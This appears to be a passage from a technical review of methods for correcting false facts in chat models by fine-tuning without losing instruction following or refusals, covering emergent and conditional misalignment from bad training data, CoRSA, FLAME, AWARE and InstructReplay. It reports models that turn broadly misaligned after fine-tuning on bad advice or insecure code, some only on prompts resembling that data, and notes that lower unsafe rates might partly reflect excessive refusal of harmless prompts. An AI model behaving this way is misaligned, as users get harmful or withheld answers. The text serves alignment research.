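An error set with 32% false targets is above the threshold for broad misalignment with health advice and below the one with code. Ordinary factual slips probably resemble the mildest level in *Knowingly Wrong* more than they resemble the health advice or the code, so broad misalignment seems unlikely at that share, though nobody has tested such a set. The more certain harm is that the model learns hundreds of false facts in place of true ones.

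A model can pass a test of general questions and still be misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations and found that it could still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the coding data. A developer should therefore also test for misalignment with prompts that resemble the correction questions.

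### Correcting bad examples or deleting them

A developer who finds false targets can delete them or replace them with correct ones. Epifano (2026) compared the two approaches in *Correct, Don't Delete*. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many ordinary conversations, then selected a fixed quarter of the bad examples at random. In one version of the data he deleted these examples, and in another he kept their prompts and had a second model write correct answers. He trained every version for the same number of steps.

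| Change to the bad examples | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Quarter deleted | 26.8% |
| Quarter corrected | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 14.1% |

Part of the difference arises because deleting a quarter of the bad advice shrinks the dataset, so the model sees the remaining bad examples more often over the same number of steps. This can't explain all of it, because the model was more misaligned with half the bad advice deleted than with a quarter corrected, even though it saw fewer bad examples in total (about 4,600 versus roughly 5,100).

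The content of the replacement seems to matter. When Epifano reworded a tenth of the bad answers but kept their claims, the rate was 29.6%, no better than with the original data. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding correct answers to new medical questions lowered the rate to 23.1%, so some of the benefit comes from good medical data, whatever the prompt. Correcting bad answers also worked better than deleting them on a second model and on bad financial advice.

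He then trained the models from the untouched mixture for another 107 steps. Misaligned replies fell to 2.4% after training on corrected answers to the original prompts, 2.5% after training on correct answers to other medical questions, and 14.9% after training on ordinary conversations. He didn't test whether the misalignment would return on prompts resembling the bad data. Most comparisons used three training runs, and the main experiments trained only a tiny adapter in one layer.

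The bad data was harmful advice, and at least half of it remained after every deletion. Epifano didn't test what happens when a developer finds and deletes every false target. The comparison is more relevant when checking catches only some of them, as it usually will. For the lighthouse question, the developer would then change 1981 to 1891 and keep the example, even though the model already knew the answer.

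## Adding instruction-following and safety terms to the loss

Removing false corrections makes an error set more accurate, but the loss in standard fine-tuning still has no term for instruction following or refusals. The most direct remedy is to add the missing terms:

L = L_fact + λ₁ L_instruction + λ₂ L_safety.

L_fact is the usual loss on the corrections. L_instruction can be the same loss on good responses to general requests, often examples saved for replay, and L_safety can be the same loss on refusals of harmful requests. Either of the last two terms can instead be a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs on those requests close to the initial model's. A training step that optimizes several terms at once is called a multi-objective update.

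### Weights, trade-offs and limits

Each weight sets how much a change in one loss counts relative to a change in another. With λ₂ = 4, a fall of 0.1 in the safety loss offsets a rise of up to 0.4 in the factual loss. But developers care about refusals and correct dates, and they can't tell from the formula how many more refusals a fall of 0.1 will produce. In practice, they have to train with several weights and test each resulting model.

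The terms also start at very different sizes. The initial model gave the first token of its refusal of the lamp request a probability of 0.95, so the loss on that token is −ln 0.95, about 0.05. The loss on the year in the lighthouse correction was about 3.0. The gradients on the two tokens' scores are −0.05 and −0.95, so with equal weights the safety term has little effect on the first training steps. Its effect grows as refusals weaken, and its gradient reaches −0.5 when the probability of the refusal token has fallen to 0.5. A larger λ₂ makes the safety term take effect earlier, but it also slows the learning of any fact that disturbs refusals.

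A model is Pareto-optimal if no other attainable model has a lower loss on one term without a higher loss on another. Any model that minimises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, provided all the weights are positive, because a model that was better on one term and no worse on the rest would have a smaller sum. But some Pareto-optimal models don't minimise the sum for any choice of weights. Suppose training could reach only three models:

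| Model | Factual loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 |

A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal. But B has a smaller sum than A only if λ₂ is above 5/3, and a smaller sum than C only if λ₂ is below 3/5, so no value of λ₂ gives B, the compromise, the smallest sum.

The developer can select it with a constraint, minimising L_fact subject to L_safety ≤ c, where c is usually the initial model's safety loss plus a small tolerance. In the example, c = 0.7 gives B. One way to enforce the limit is to raise λ₂ while the safety loss exceeds c and lower it, to zero if possible, when the loss is within the limit. A fixed weight would keep influencing training even when the model's refusals were not at risk. However, the limit covers only the requests the developer uses to measure the safety loss. It also applies to an average, which can stay under c even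 if the model starts complying with a few requests it previously refused.

### Gradient conflict and projection

As an example of gradient conflict, suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients of the factual and alignment losses are g_fact = (3, 1) and g_align = (−1, 2). Their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. A gradient descent step on the factual loss with a small learning rate η changes the alignment loss by about −η × (−1) = +η, so learning the fact makes alignment worse.

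Projection removes the part of g_fact that opposes g_align:

g_fact − (g_fact · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align = (3, 1) + ⅕(−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4).

The dot product of (2.8, 1.4) with g_align is zero, so the step leaves the alignment loss unchanged to first order. In this example, the factual loss falls only slightly less, by 9.8η instead of 10η.

PCGrad, a widely used version of this method, removes from each conflicting gradient the component that opposes the other, then adds the results. In the example, g_align becomes (−0.7, 2.1) and the combined direction is (2.1, 3.5), which lowers the factual loss by 9.8η and the alignment loss by 4.9η. Adding the original gradients gives (2, 3), a slightly shorter step that also lowers both losses, by 9η and 4η, so a weighted sum can still work when gradients conflict.

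The sum fails when one gradient is much smaller than the other. If g_align were a tenth as long, the plain sum would be (2.9, 1.2), and the alignment loss would rise. A chat model that already refuses reliably starts factual correction in roughly this situation. Projection still works because it depends on the direction of g_align, not its length, but a developer who estimates a tiny gradient from a few examples may get the direction wrong.

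Projection also leaves a second-order change in the alignment loss, ½η² dᵀHd, where d is the projected direction and H is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. If refusals depend on sharply curved directions, as Springer and colleagues argue, this change could matter. Recomputing the projection at each step corrects some of the drift, but only after it has begun. Guo and colleagues found that even low-conflict examples weakened refusals, which is another reason not to rely on projection alone.

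### CoRSA: separating the new fact from the old one

Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, use PCGrad in a method called CoRSA, which has two objectives. The first teaches the model the new answer. The second separates that answer from the old one, because a model can learn a new answer in ordinary fine-tuning and still assign the old one a high probability. Both objectives concern facts, so CoRSA doesn't project factual gradients against alignment gradients.

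The second objective is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x)] ),

where p is the current model's probability, p₀ the initial model's, σ the function 1/(1 + e^−z), and β a constant, here 0.1. In the lighthouse example, 1891 is preferred and 1874 rejected. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If training raises the probability of 1891 from 0.05 to 0.5 and lowers that of 1874 from 0.6 to 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.55.

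Unlike standard fine-tuning, DPO uses the model's wrong answer as training data. Its loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the new answer and the wrong one, so the loss can fall even while both answers become less likely. CoRSA guards against this by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the new answer, with equal weight.

CoRSA also uses sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, the training program moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions that survive small later changes. Let m be the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, and let γ be its value after training. If a later update moves the weights by Δ, then

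new lead ≥ γ + ∇m · Δ − ½κ‖Δ‖²,

where κ bounds the curvature of m. DPO increases γ, and sharpness-aware minimization is meant to reduce κ. The price is a training time 1.8 to 2.5 times that of ordinary LoRA.

The table gives the share of reworded questions that two chat models answered with the new fact, on three standard collections of factual updates.

| Updates | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B, CoRSA | Qwen-3-4B, LoRA | Qwen-3-4B, CoRSA |
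|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 49.3% | 66.3% | 25.3% | 39.7% |
| ZsRE | 70.4% | 72.6% | 69.0% | 72.1% |
| MQuAKE | 91.0% | 96.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |

On CounterFact, Qwen still gave the old answer to 9.8% of reworded questions after LoRA training, but to 1.3% after CoRSA. Nguyen and colleagues also updated Llama repeatedly with facts that change over time, such as who runs a company. Its accuracy on facts taught earlier fell by 27 points with CoRSA and 55 with LoRA.

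Projection contributed less to these results than the other parts did. Removing it lowered Llama's CounterFact score from 66.3% to 63.4%, compared with 61.1% without DPO and 52.8% without sharpness-aware minimization. Qwen's score fell further without projection, from 39.7% to 30.3%. Removing projection changed MMLU scores by less than a point, so there is no sign that it protected general knowledge.

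The factual experiments tested for side effects only with MMLU, and ordinary LoRA barely lowered that score either. Shi and colleagues found that MMLU can stay level while instruction following collapses. In a separate experiment on changes to programming libraries, CoRSA reduced Qwen's score on unrelated coding problems from 62.8% to 59.2%. Qwen solved one more of these problems after CoRSA than after LoRA.

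### FLAME: separate preferences for accuracy and helpfulness

CoRSA trains the model to prefer a fact from an outside source over its own answer. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model this way can make it less truthful about other things.

In a pilot study, Llama-2 7B wrote biographies both from memory and with retrieved documents. About 39% of the claims written from memory were correct, compared with 55% of those written with documents. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the biographies written with documents, then used DPO to make it prefer them to those written from memory. Afterward, when the model wrote from memory about a set of test subjects, only 23.5% of its claims were correct, and the average biography contained 35 false claims, up from 22. DPO on pairs of the model's own drafts, ranked by accuracy, instead raised the share of correct claims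 to 41.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested short answers and kept the ordinary loss alongside DPO, so CoRSA may do less harm. They didn't check whether CoRSA made the model invent more facts in longer answers about other subjects.

FLAME is a recipe for general chat training. It avoids facts the model doesn't know, so it can't teach the model corrections, but it is a well-documented early attempt to train for accuracy and helpfulness together. It first uses a version of Llama-2 70B, already fine-tuned on human-written answers, to decide which instructions need a factual response. These include "Please give me a brief history of coffee" but not "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon".

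FLAME uses 3,200 instructions for supervised fine-tuning. It keeps the human answers to the non-factual instructions, but replaces the answer to each factual one with ten responses sampled from the pre-trained model, which is prompted with five similar instructions and their human answers. The new responses therefore contain mostly information the model had already stored, though some of it is false.

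The second stage uses DPO on about 20,000 further instructions, with four sampled responses to each. The model rates how well each response follows the instruction, which produces one set of preference pairs. For factual instructions, a separate scorer splits each response into claims, checks them against retrieved documents, and computes the share that are correct. The most and least accurate responses form a second pair, unless their instruction-following ratings differ by more than half a point. Training combines both sets of pairs without an explicit λ, so the balance between instruction following and factuality depends on how many pairs of each kind the data contain.

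The table compares versions of Llama-2 70B. The win rate is how often a judge model preferred a version's responses to those of the standard recipe on 805 AlpacaEval instructions.

| Training | Win rate | Biography claims correct | Correct / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers only | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| + instruction pairs (standard recipe) | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 |
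| + factual pairs | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| + both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| Full FLAME (with sorted answers) | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 |

Adding only instruction pairs made the model much more helpful but its biographies less accurate, while adding only factual pairs made the biographies more accurate, with a smaller gain in helpfulness. FLAME, which used both, gained 5.6 points of accuracy over the standard recipe with no measurable loss of helpfulness. It didn't restore all the accuracy lost in chat training. The pre-trained model, given five example biographies, was still more accurate, with 53.1% of its claims right, though its biographies contained fewer correct claims, about 15 each.

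Sorting the instructions was important. When Lin and colleagues built factual pairs for every instruction, the win rate of the version with both kinds of pair fell from 51.7% to 46.8%, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. The evidence for keeping the two scores separate is weaker. Choosing the factual pairs by a weighted sum of both ratings gave almost the same accuracy (45.1%) and a win rate of 50.1%. The difference in win rate is about 13 of the 805 instructions, which could easily be chance.

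### Adjusting the safety term during training

A fixed λ₂ applies the same pressure to a lighthouse date as to a request for sabotage. Goel and colleagues vary the pressure with an estimate of risk. At training step t, they minimise

L = (1 − β_t) L_task + β_t L_KL, with β_t = 0.1 + 0.8 s_t,

where L_KL penalises distance from the initial model and s_t is a risk score between 0 and 1. A batch with a score of 0.05 puts 14% of the weight on the penalty, and one with a score of 0.95 puts 86% on it. Averaging the score with those of earlier batches can smooth sudden jumps.

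The experiments tested two ways to produce the score. The first is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether a harmful response will follow. The second is a separate judge model, gpt-oss-20b, that rates the responses of both the initial and current models. The classifier added almost no training time, and the judge added about 18%.

After 20 passes through 300 examples, all of them harmful, five chat models trained with the method gave unsafe responses to between 2% and 9% of harmful requests, compared with 96% or more after standard fine-tuning. But a fixed penalty with 90% of the weight did nearly as well on the two models for which Goel and colleagues reported it, since an adaptive weight has little reason to change when every example is harmful. The fixed penalty left unsafe rates of 9.3% and 6.7%, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% for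 the adaptive version.

Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, begin with a constraint, which limits the model's expected misalignment to ε. They then replace it with a weighted term, and ε disappears from the training rule. Their method, AWARE, therefore doesn't guarantee any particular limit. For each training prompt, it works as follows:

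1. The current model writes four responses, and a fixed verifier model scores each from 0 to 1 for safety or factual accuracy.
2. If the mean score is below 0.3 and the spread below 0.15, the program replaces the training answer with a refusal or an admission of ignorance.
3. Otherwise, it sets a gate between 0 and 1. The gate is near 0 when all four responses score well, and higher when the scores are low or vary widely.
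4. The gate divides the update between the ordinary loss on the training answer and a policy gradient, which makes the model's better-scoring responses more likely and its worse ones less likely.

For example, if the four scores were 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the policy gradient would mainly lower the probability of the last response. Bhatt and colleagues report that a fixed weight of 0.1 on the policy gradient left the model harmful, while a weight of 10 made training unstable. A fixed weight between these might still work, since they differ by a factor of 100.

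AWARE worked almost as well with a poor verifier. In a run where a tenth of the training data was harmful, switching from a verifier with 79% accuracy on test responses to one with 65% raised the rate of harmful responses from 33.7% to 37.3%.

Both methods take their signal from the training prompts, which seriously limits their use for factual correction. Questions about lighthouses are harmless, so Goel and colleagues' risk score should stay near zero and their penalty near its minimum, even if the model is refusing other requests less often. With a safety verifier, AWARE would score all four lighthouse answers highly, close its gate, and become standard fine-tuning.

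With its factual verifier, AWARE could cause a worse problem by replacing corrections with admissions of ignorance. The initial model gets the questions in an error set wrong, and the verifier caps the score of any answer containing a false fact at 0.2. Four consistently wrong answers would therefore meet the test in the second step and trigger the replacement. The model might then stop giving the wrong year, 1874, but never learn that the correct one is 1891.

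### Is the safety–utility trade-off an artifact?

Goel and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between safety and usefulness is "an artifact of non-adaptive training objectives". This is plausible in principle for factual corrections. Knowing when a lighthouse was built doesn't conflict with refusing harmful requests, so a model that knows the date and refuses as before could well exist. The evidence has to show that adaptive training finds such a model where fixed objectives can't.

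Both papers compare their methods with an earlier fixed objective, which Goel and colleagues call Constrained SFT and Bhatt and colleagues call DPO-C. This objective slows the learning of a target token as its probability rises above the initial model's, most strongly for the second to fifth tokens. Once one of those tokens is ten times as likely as it was under the initial model, its gradient shrinks to about 2% of its usual size, compared with 89% for a token later in the response. This protects the opening words of a refusal. The objective also suits a full-sentence correction better than a bare "1891", because the year comes late in the sentence, where learning is slowed less.

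Goel and colleagues used school mathematics for their test on harmless data. Each cell below gives mathematics accuracy, then the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe responses. The initial safety figures come from their experiment on harmful data.

| Model | Initial | Standard fine-tuning | Constrained SFT | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 86.7% / 1.4% | 65.8% / 29.0% | 69.0% / 22.3% | 69.6% / 19.0% |
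| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% / 0.3% | 73.6% / 12.3% | 75.1% / 3.7% | 77.2% / 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6% / 5.0% | 62.8% / 10.7% | 65.0% / 1.3% | 65.5% / 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2% / 4.1% | 74.1% / 14.3% | 79.3% / 12.7% | 78.5% / 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% / 8.7% | 66.6% / 14.0% | 72.9% / 20.0% | 70.2% / 13.3% |

The adaptive method beat standard fine-tuning on both measures for all five models. But four of the models became less accurate in the subject they were trained on, with every method. For those four, staying closer to the initial model naturally improves both scores, so their results are little evidence about whether gains in accuracy reduce safety. Only Qwen2.5-3B improved, and its results fit a trade-off between accuracy and safety. Constrained SFT gave it the highest accuracy but produced unsafe responses most often, while the adaptive method was less accurate and safer.

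A small drawback also appeared when Goel and colleagues mixed ordinary Alpaca instructions with 1% to 9% harmful examples. The adaptive method kept unsafe responses at 9% or below, compared with at least 63% for standard fine-tuning. But standard fine-tuning had the higher win rate on Alpaca instructions in 21 of 25 comparisons, with an average lead of about two points.

Bhatt and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B show the same choice on harmless Alpaca data. A judge model scored answer quality for correctness and faithfulness. The other columns give the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response after training on data with different proportions of harmful examples.

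| Training | Answer quality, no harmful data | Harmful responses, none | 10% harmful data | 40% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 74.2 | 71.5% | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| DPO-C | 68.7 | 18.5% | 52.3% | 68.3% |
| AWARE | 76.7 | 22.3% | 34.3% | 34.9% |

On harmless data, AWARE was safer and gave better answers than LoRA alone. DPO-C was slightly safer than AWARE but gave worse answers. AWARE had a clear safety advantage only when the data contained harmful examples, which a set of factual corrections normally doesn't. The experiments used one random seed unless otherwise noted, and the 3.8-point gap between DPO-C and AWARE is small compared with the differences between seeds that Fraser and colleagues measured.

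These results support a narrower claim than Goel and colleagues make. Standard fine-tuning often reduces safety without any benefit, and a better objective can restore much of that safety. Showing that the trade-off itself is an artifact would require an experiment in which a model learns something useful, its refusals stay at their initial level, and no well-tuned fixed penalty can achieve the same result.

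### Behaviours left untested

No experiment here measured all the behaviours that a developer correcting facts would want to keep.

| Method | Learning of new facts | Instruction following | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRSA | Reworded questions | Not tested | Not tested |
| FLAME | Not tested | Judged chat quality | Not tested |
| Goel and colleagues | Not tested | Judged chat quality | Several tests |
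| AWARE | Not tested | Judged answer quality | One main test |

None of the four used IFEval or a similar test of checkable instructions. They also didn't report how often the models refused harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the lower rates of unsafe responses could partly reflect excessive caution.

FLAME and AWARE did measure factual accuracy, but on facts that their training didn't target. In a separate run from the safety experiments, AWARE reduced Llama-3.2-3B's false answers to difficult questions from 27.1% before training to 12.5%, and raised its true answers from 34.4% to 50.3%. In the remaining responses, whose share hardly changed, the model said it didn't know. Bhatt and colleagues chose these questions because they thought the model didn't know the answers, so the 16-point rise in true answers suggests that the model knew more than they assumed or that the judge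 was lenient.

The full three-term loss therefore remains untested on an error set. A fair trial would mix general instructions and harmful requests into the training batches with the corrections, so that the instruction and safety terms measure the behaviour they are meant to protect. It would also include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because a safety term computed only on refusals rewards a model for refusing everything.

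## Replaying the model's own answers during correction

Shi and colleagues tested part of such a mixture. Their method, InstructReplay, is meant to protect the way a chat model responds. It adds general instructions, but no harmful requests, to every training batch and penalises the model for drifting from the initial model's responses to those instructions. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty to protect facts a model already knew.

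### How InstructReplay works

Before training, the initial model answers 9,600 general prompts once each. Shi and colleagues took the prompts from a public dataset, in equal shares of instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, coding and translation, and ignored the dataset's answers. They sampled the responses at random and capped them at 512 tokens, which cut off 34% to 41% of them, depending on the model. They didn't check the responses for correctness, since even a wrong solution records how the initial model behaves.

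Training takes 300 steps, each with 32 corrections and 32 saved responses, so the model sees every item once. The loss on the corrections, L_fact, is the one from standard fine-tuning. The loss on the saved responses is

L_replay = mean over (r, z) of (1/|z|) Σ_t KL( p₀(· | r, z_1, …, z_{t−1}) ‖ p_θ(· | r, z_1, …, z_{t−1}) ),

where r is a general prompt, z is the initial model's response to it, and p₀ and p_θ are the next-token probabilities of the initial model and the model in training. Training minimises L_fact + λL_replay, with λ = 0.25.

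Suppose a prompt asks for a letter, and the initial model begins its reply with "Dear" with probability 0.8 and "Please" with probability 0.1. Training starts from this model, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero at first. After a few hundred corrections, the model in training might give "Dear" 0.3 and "Please" 0.5. The penalty's gradient on each token's score is p_θ − p₀, which grows in size as the model's probabilities move away from the initial ones. Here it is −0.5 for "Dear" and +0.4 for "Please", so at the next step the penalty raises the score of "Dear" and lowers that of "Please".

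The penalty compares the models only at the saved positions. For a small change δ to the weights,

L_replay ≈ ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the mean of Jᵀ(diag(p₀) − p₀p₀ᵀ)J over those positions,

and J holds the rate at which each token's score changes with each weight. If δ leaves every score at the saved positions unchanged, then Jδ = 0 and the penalty is zero, whatever δ does to other replies. A change that made the model explain how to sabotage the Port Ansel lamp, but left the saved letters and solutions alone, would cost nothing. Most changes to shared weights affect many prompts at once, so replay can also protect prompts that resemble the saved ones, but the formula gives no assurance about the rest.

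### What replay preserved

Shi and colleagues used the same three chat models and two subjects as when they measured the collapse in answer length. Each cell shows acquisition first and forgetting second, both in points.

| Model and subject | Standard fine-tuning | InstructReplay |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, engineering | 7.6 / 25.1 | 5.7 / 4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, engineering | 8.8 / 20.3 | 10.0 / 1.4 |
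| Phi-4-mini, engineering | 9.6 / 23.5 | 10.0 / 2.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B, biomedicine | 20.9 / 43.0 | 22.5 / 4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, biomedicine | 18.6 / 19.7 | 18.8 / 0.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, biomedicine | 26.0 / 36.8 | 26.2 / 1.4 |
| Mean | 15.23 / 28.07 | 15.49 / 2.44 |

Replay removed more than 90% of the forgetting, and the models learned as many facts as before. The gains in engineering look small partly because 138 of the 512 test questions had faulty or disputed answer cards, and Shi and colleagues counted them as unanswered for every model.

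After standard fine-tuning on biomedical facts, SmolLM3 passed 9% of the IFEval prompts. With replay it passed 67.5%, close to its initial 71%. When asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, it wrote 195 words in lowercase with replay, but only one capitalised sentence after standard fine-tuning. Even with replay, SmolLM3 solved seven fewer of the 64 programming problems than it had initially, whichever of the two subjects it was trained on. Across all the models, the pass rate on instructions that combine demands, such as repeating the prompt before answering it, fell from 73% to 60% with replay and to 10% with standard fine-tuning.

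The replay prompts cover mathematics, code and formatting instructions, and the benchmarks test much the same abilities. Shi and colleagues found no shared wording between the two, but a model that rehearses these abilities should do well on the benchmarks anyway. They didn't test abilities missing from the replay prompts, such as refusing harmful requests or handling long documents.

### Which part of replay does the work

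To find out why the method works, Shi and colleagues changed what the model replayed and kept the weight, the schedule and the corrections the same.

| What the model replays or matches | Change in IFEval (points) | Acquisition | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| Initial model's probabilities on the factual answers | −43.3 | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Its probabilities on unprompted samples | −14.2 | 15.6 | 9.2 |
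| The dataset's answers to the general prompts | −7.4 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Its own answers, as sampled tokens | −4.0 | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| Its own answers, with full probabilities (InstructReplay) | −2.6 | 15.5 | 2.4 |

A penalty on the factual answers hardly helped instruction following. It applies at exactly the positions that the corrections are meant to change, and it does not cover tasks such as writing letters or lists. It was also applied to only about a tenth as many tokens as InstructReplay, so the choice of context may not be the only reason for its weak result.

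The comparison with unprompted samples is cleaner, because Shi and colleagues matched the number of tokens. An unprompted sample is text the model generates from only the start-of-text marker, outside the chat template. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that a KL penalty on self-generated text nearly eliminated forgetting, even with fast training at a high learning rate, unless the model was close to its capacity. Its recipe for chat models used one sample for every four corrections, five passes through the data and weights of 1, 3 or 10. Shi and colleagues used the same sampling but not the rest of the recipe, so the 9.2 points of forgetting measure the harm from leaving the chat template, not the quality of the original method.

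Forgetting also seems to depend on who wrote the replayed answers. With the same prompts and training loss, the dataset's answers led to more than twice as much forgetting as the model's own. Part of the gap comes from SmolLM3, whose MMLU score fell by 18 points in one subject and 12 in the other. Half of the dataset's academic answers began with an empty reasoning block, which the model had started to copy. But when Shi and colleagues removed the blocks and retrained, the MMLU scores didn't recover, and they have no explanation for the rest of the drop. Without SmolLM3, forgetting averages 5.8 points with the dataset's answers and 2.4 with the model's own, though for Qwen3 in biomedicine the dataset's answers did slightly better.

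Matching full probabilities improved little on training on the saved tokens. If Z is a token sampled from p₀, and e_Z is the vector with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, the gradient of the ordinary loss on Z is p_θ − e_Z. Its average over samples is p_θ − p₀, which is also the gradient of the KL penalty, so sampling only adds noise. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of corrections and saved responses, without running a second copy of the model during training.

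Shi and colleagues scored each method by its acquisition minus its forgetting, then resampled the test questions to calculate 95% intervals for the differences between methods. InstructReplay scored clearly higher than unprompted samples in four of the six settings and clearly higher than the dataset's answers in two. It did not differ clearly from sampled tokens in any setting.

A developer without a collection of general prompts can have a model write them. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024) prompts a base model with a few example instructions and answers to generate new pairs in the same style. It then refines the answers and mixes a selection of the pairs with the new training data. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also uses the model itself to reconstruct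 general training data. Shi and colleagues didn't compare InstructReplay with either method.

### The weight on the penalty and the cost

With λ = 0, the method is standard fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues tried three other values of λ on the engineering facts. Each cell again lists acquisition first and forgetting second.

| λ | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 / 25.1 | 8.8 / 20.3 |
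| 0.25 | 5.7 / 4.7 | 10.0 / 1.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 / 5.7 | 8.8 / 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.7 / 5.1 | 7.4 / 1.2 |

A weight of λ = 0.25 gave nearly all the protection. Making it 16 times larger hardly reduced forgetting further and lowered Qwen3's acquisition by a quarter. This fits the idea that learning the facts never required the model to answer general prompts differently, so a small weight was enough to keep those answers from changing. It also means developers can probably pick a reasonable λ without a long search.

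Replay doubles the number of sequences in each training step. Because the saved responses are long, it adds roughly ten times as many response tokens as the corrections contain. Training on the biomedical facts still took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model, and a developer can reuse the saved responses for later rounds of correction. The models were small and the runs were short, and nobody has shown that one pass of replay would preserve the behavior of a much larger model or that the protection would last through thousands of steps.

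### Changing the corrections instead

Another approach leaves out general prompts and makes the wording of the corrections closer to the model's own output. The simplest version is self-rewriting, from *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024). The developer gives the initial model the question and the correct answer, has it rewrite the answer in its own words, and trains on the rewritten version. For the lighthouse, the new target might be "The Port Ansel lighthouse began operating in 1891, guiding ships into the harbour." The model already assigns high probability to most of this sentence, so the training signal comes mainly from the year. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the rewritten answers were longer than the originals, averaging 40 to 142 tokens in different settings, compared with about 30.

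Rewriting can damage the correction. Of 192 sampled rewrites that should have contained numbers, 14 had lost at least one. In another rewrite, SmolLM3 spelled out the name of a graphics system in a way that the source didn't support. Such damage is more likely with an error set, because its questions are ones on which the model's own knowledge is poor. A developer should at least check that each rewrite keeps the corrected fact, such as "1891".

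On-policy self-distillation goes further and trains the model on answers it writes during training. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the model as its own teacher by showing the teacher a demonstration of the right answer. For a factual correction, each step works as follows:

1. The current model answers the question without seeing the correction.
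2. The teacher, a copy of the model with the correction in its prompt, gives its next-token probabilities at every position in that answer.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the model generates "The lighthouse first operated in 1874." Just before the year, it gives 1891 a probability of 0.05, while the teacher, with the correction in its context, gives it 0.95. The gradient on the score of 1891 is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, almost as strong as in standard fine-tuning, even though the model never generated 1891. At the other positions, the model and teacher should mostly assign similar probabilities, so little else changes.

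Shenfeld and colleagues report that this taught models new skills and knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning did, with much less forgetting. Shi and colleagues found less favourable results: their models gained only 8.5 points on the new facts and lost 14.2 to forgetting. The models' responses to IFEval prompts also shrank to about a third of their original length, perhaps because a teacher given a one-sentence correction tends to answer in one sentence too. Small models may also make poor teachers, and Shi and colleagues didn't tune each method separately.

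*RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines rewriting with a teacher. The initial model rewrites each answer, and a sentence encoder compares the rewrite with the original. If the two are similar enough, a stronger model merges them, several judge models score the results, and the best one becomes the target. Otherwise the original answer is the target. Training then combines ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers with a KL penalty on answers that the current model generates. The teacher for this penalty is the initial model with the chosen answer in its prompt. The penalty's weight is the ratio of the two losses' running averages, which keeps either loss from dominating.

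In Li and colleagues' own tests on three small models and five subjects, RAFT raised accuracy in the subject by 23.2% over standard fine-tuning and IFEval by 10.2%, both in relative terms. Three of RAFT's five authors later wrote *InstructReplay*, so they had no obvious reason to run their earlier method badly. Their comparison gave these averages over the six settings:

| Method | Acquisition | Forgetting | IFEval response length, relative to the initial model | GPU-hours per model, biomedicine |
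|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 15.2 | 28.1 | 0.11 | Not recorded |
| Self-rewriting | 12.7 | 11.5 | 0.53 | 0.7–1.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 8.5 | 14.2 | 0.34 | 3.6–9.1 |
| RAFT | 16.2 | 14.0 | 0.52 | 4.8–7.9 |
| InstructReplay | 15.5 | 2.4 | 0.85 | 1.6–2.2 |

The times don't include preparing the rewritten answers and saved responses. All three alternatives cut forgetting by about half or more, but they train only on factual questions, so they don't directly protect the model's ability to write letters or code. RAFT's small lead in acquisition may be partly due to the judges, since models from the same families as the judges helped choose its training answers.

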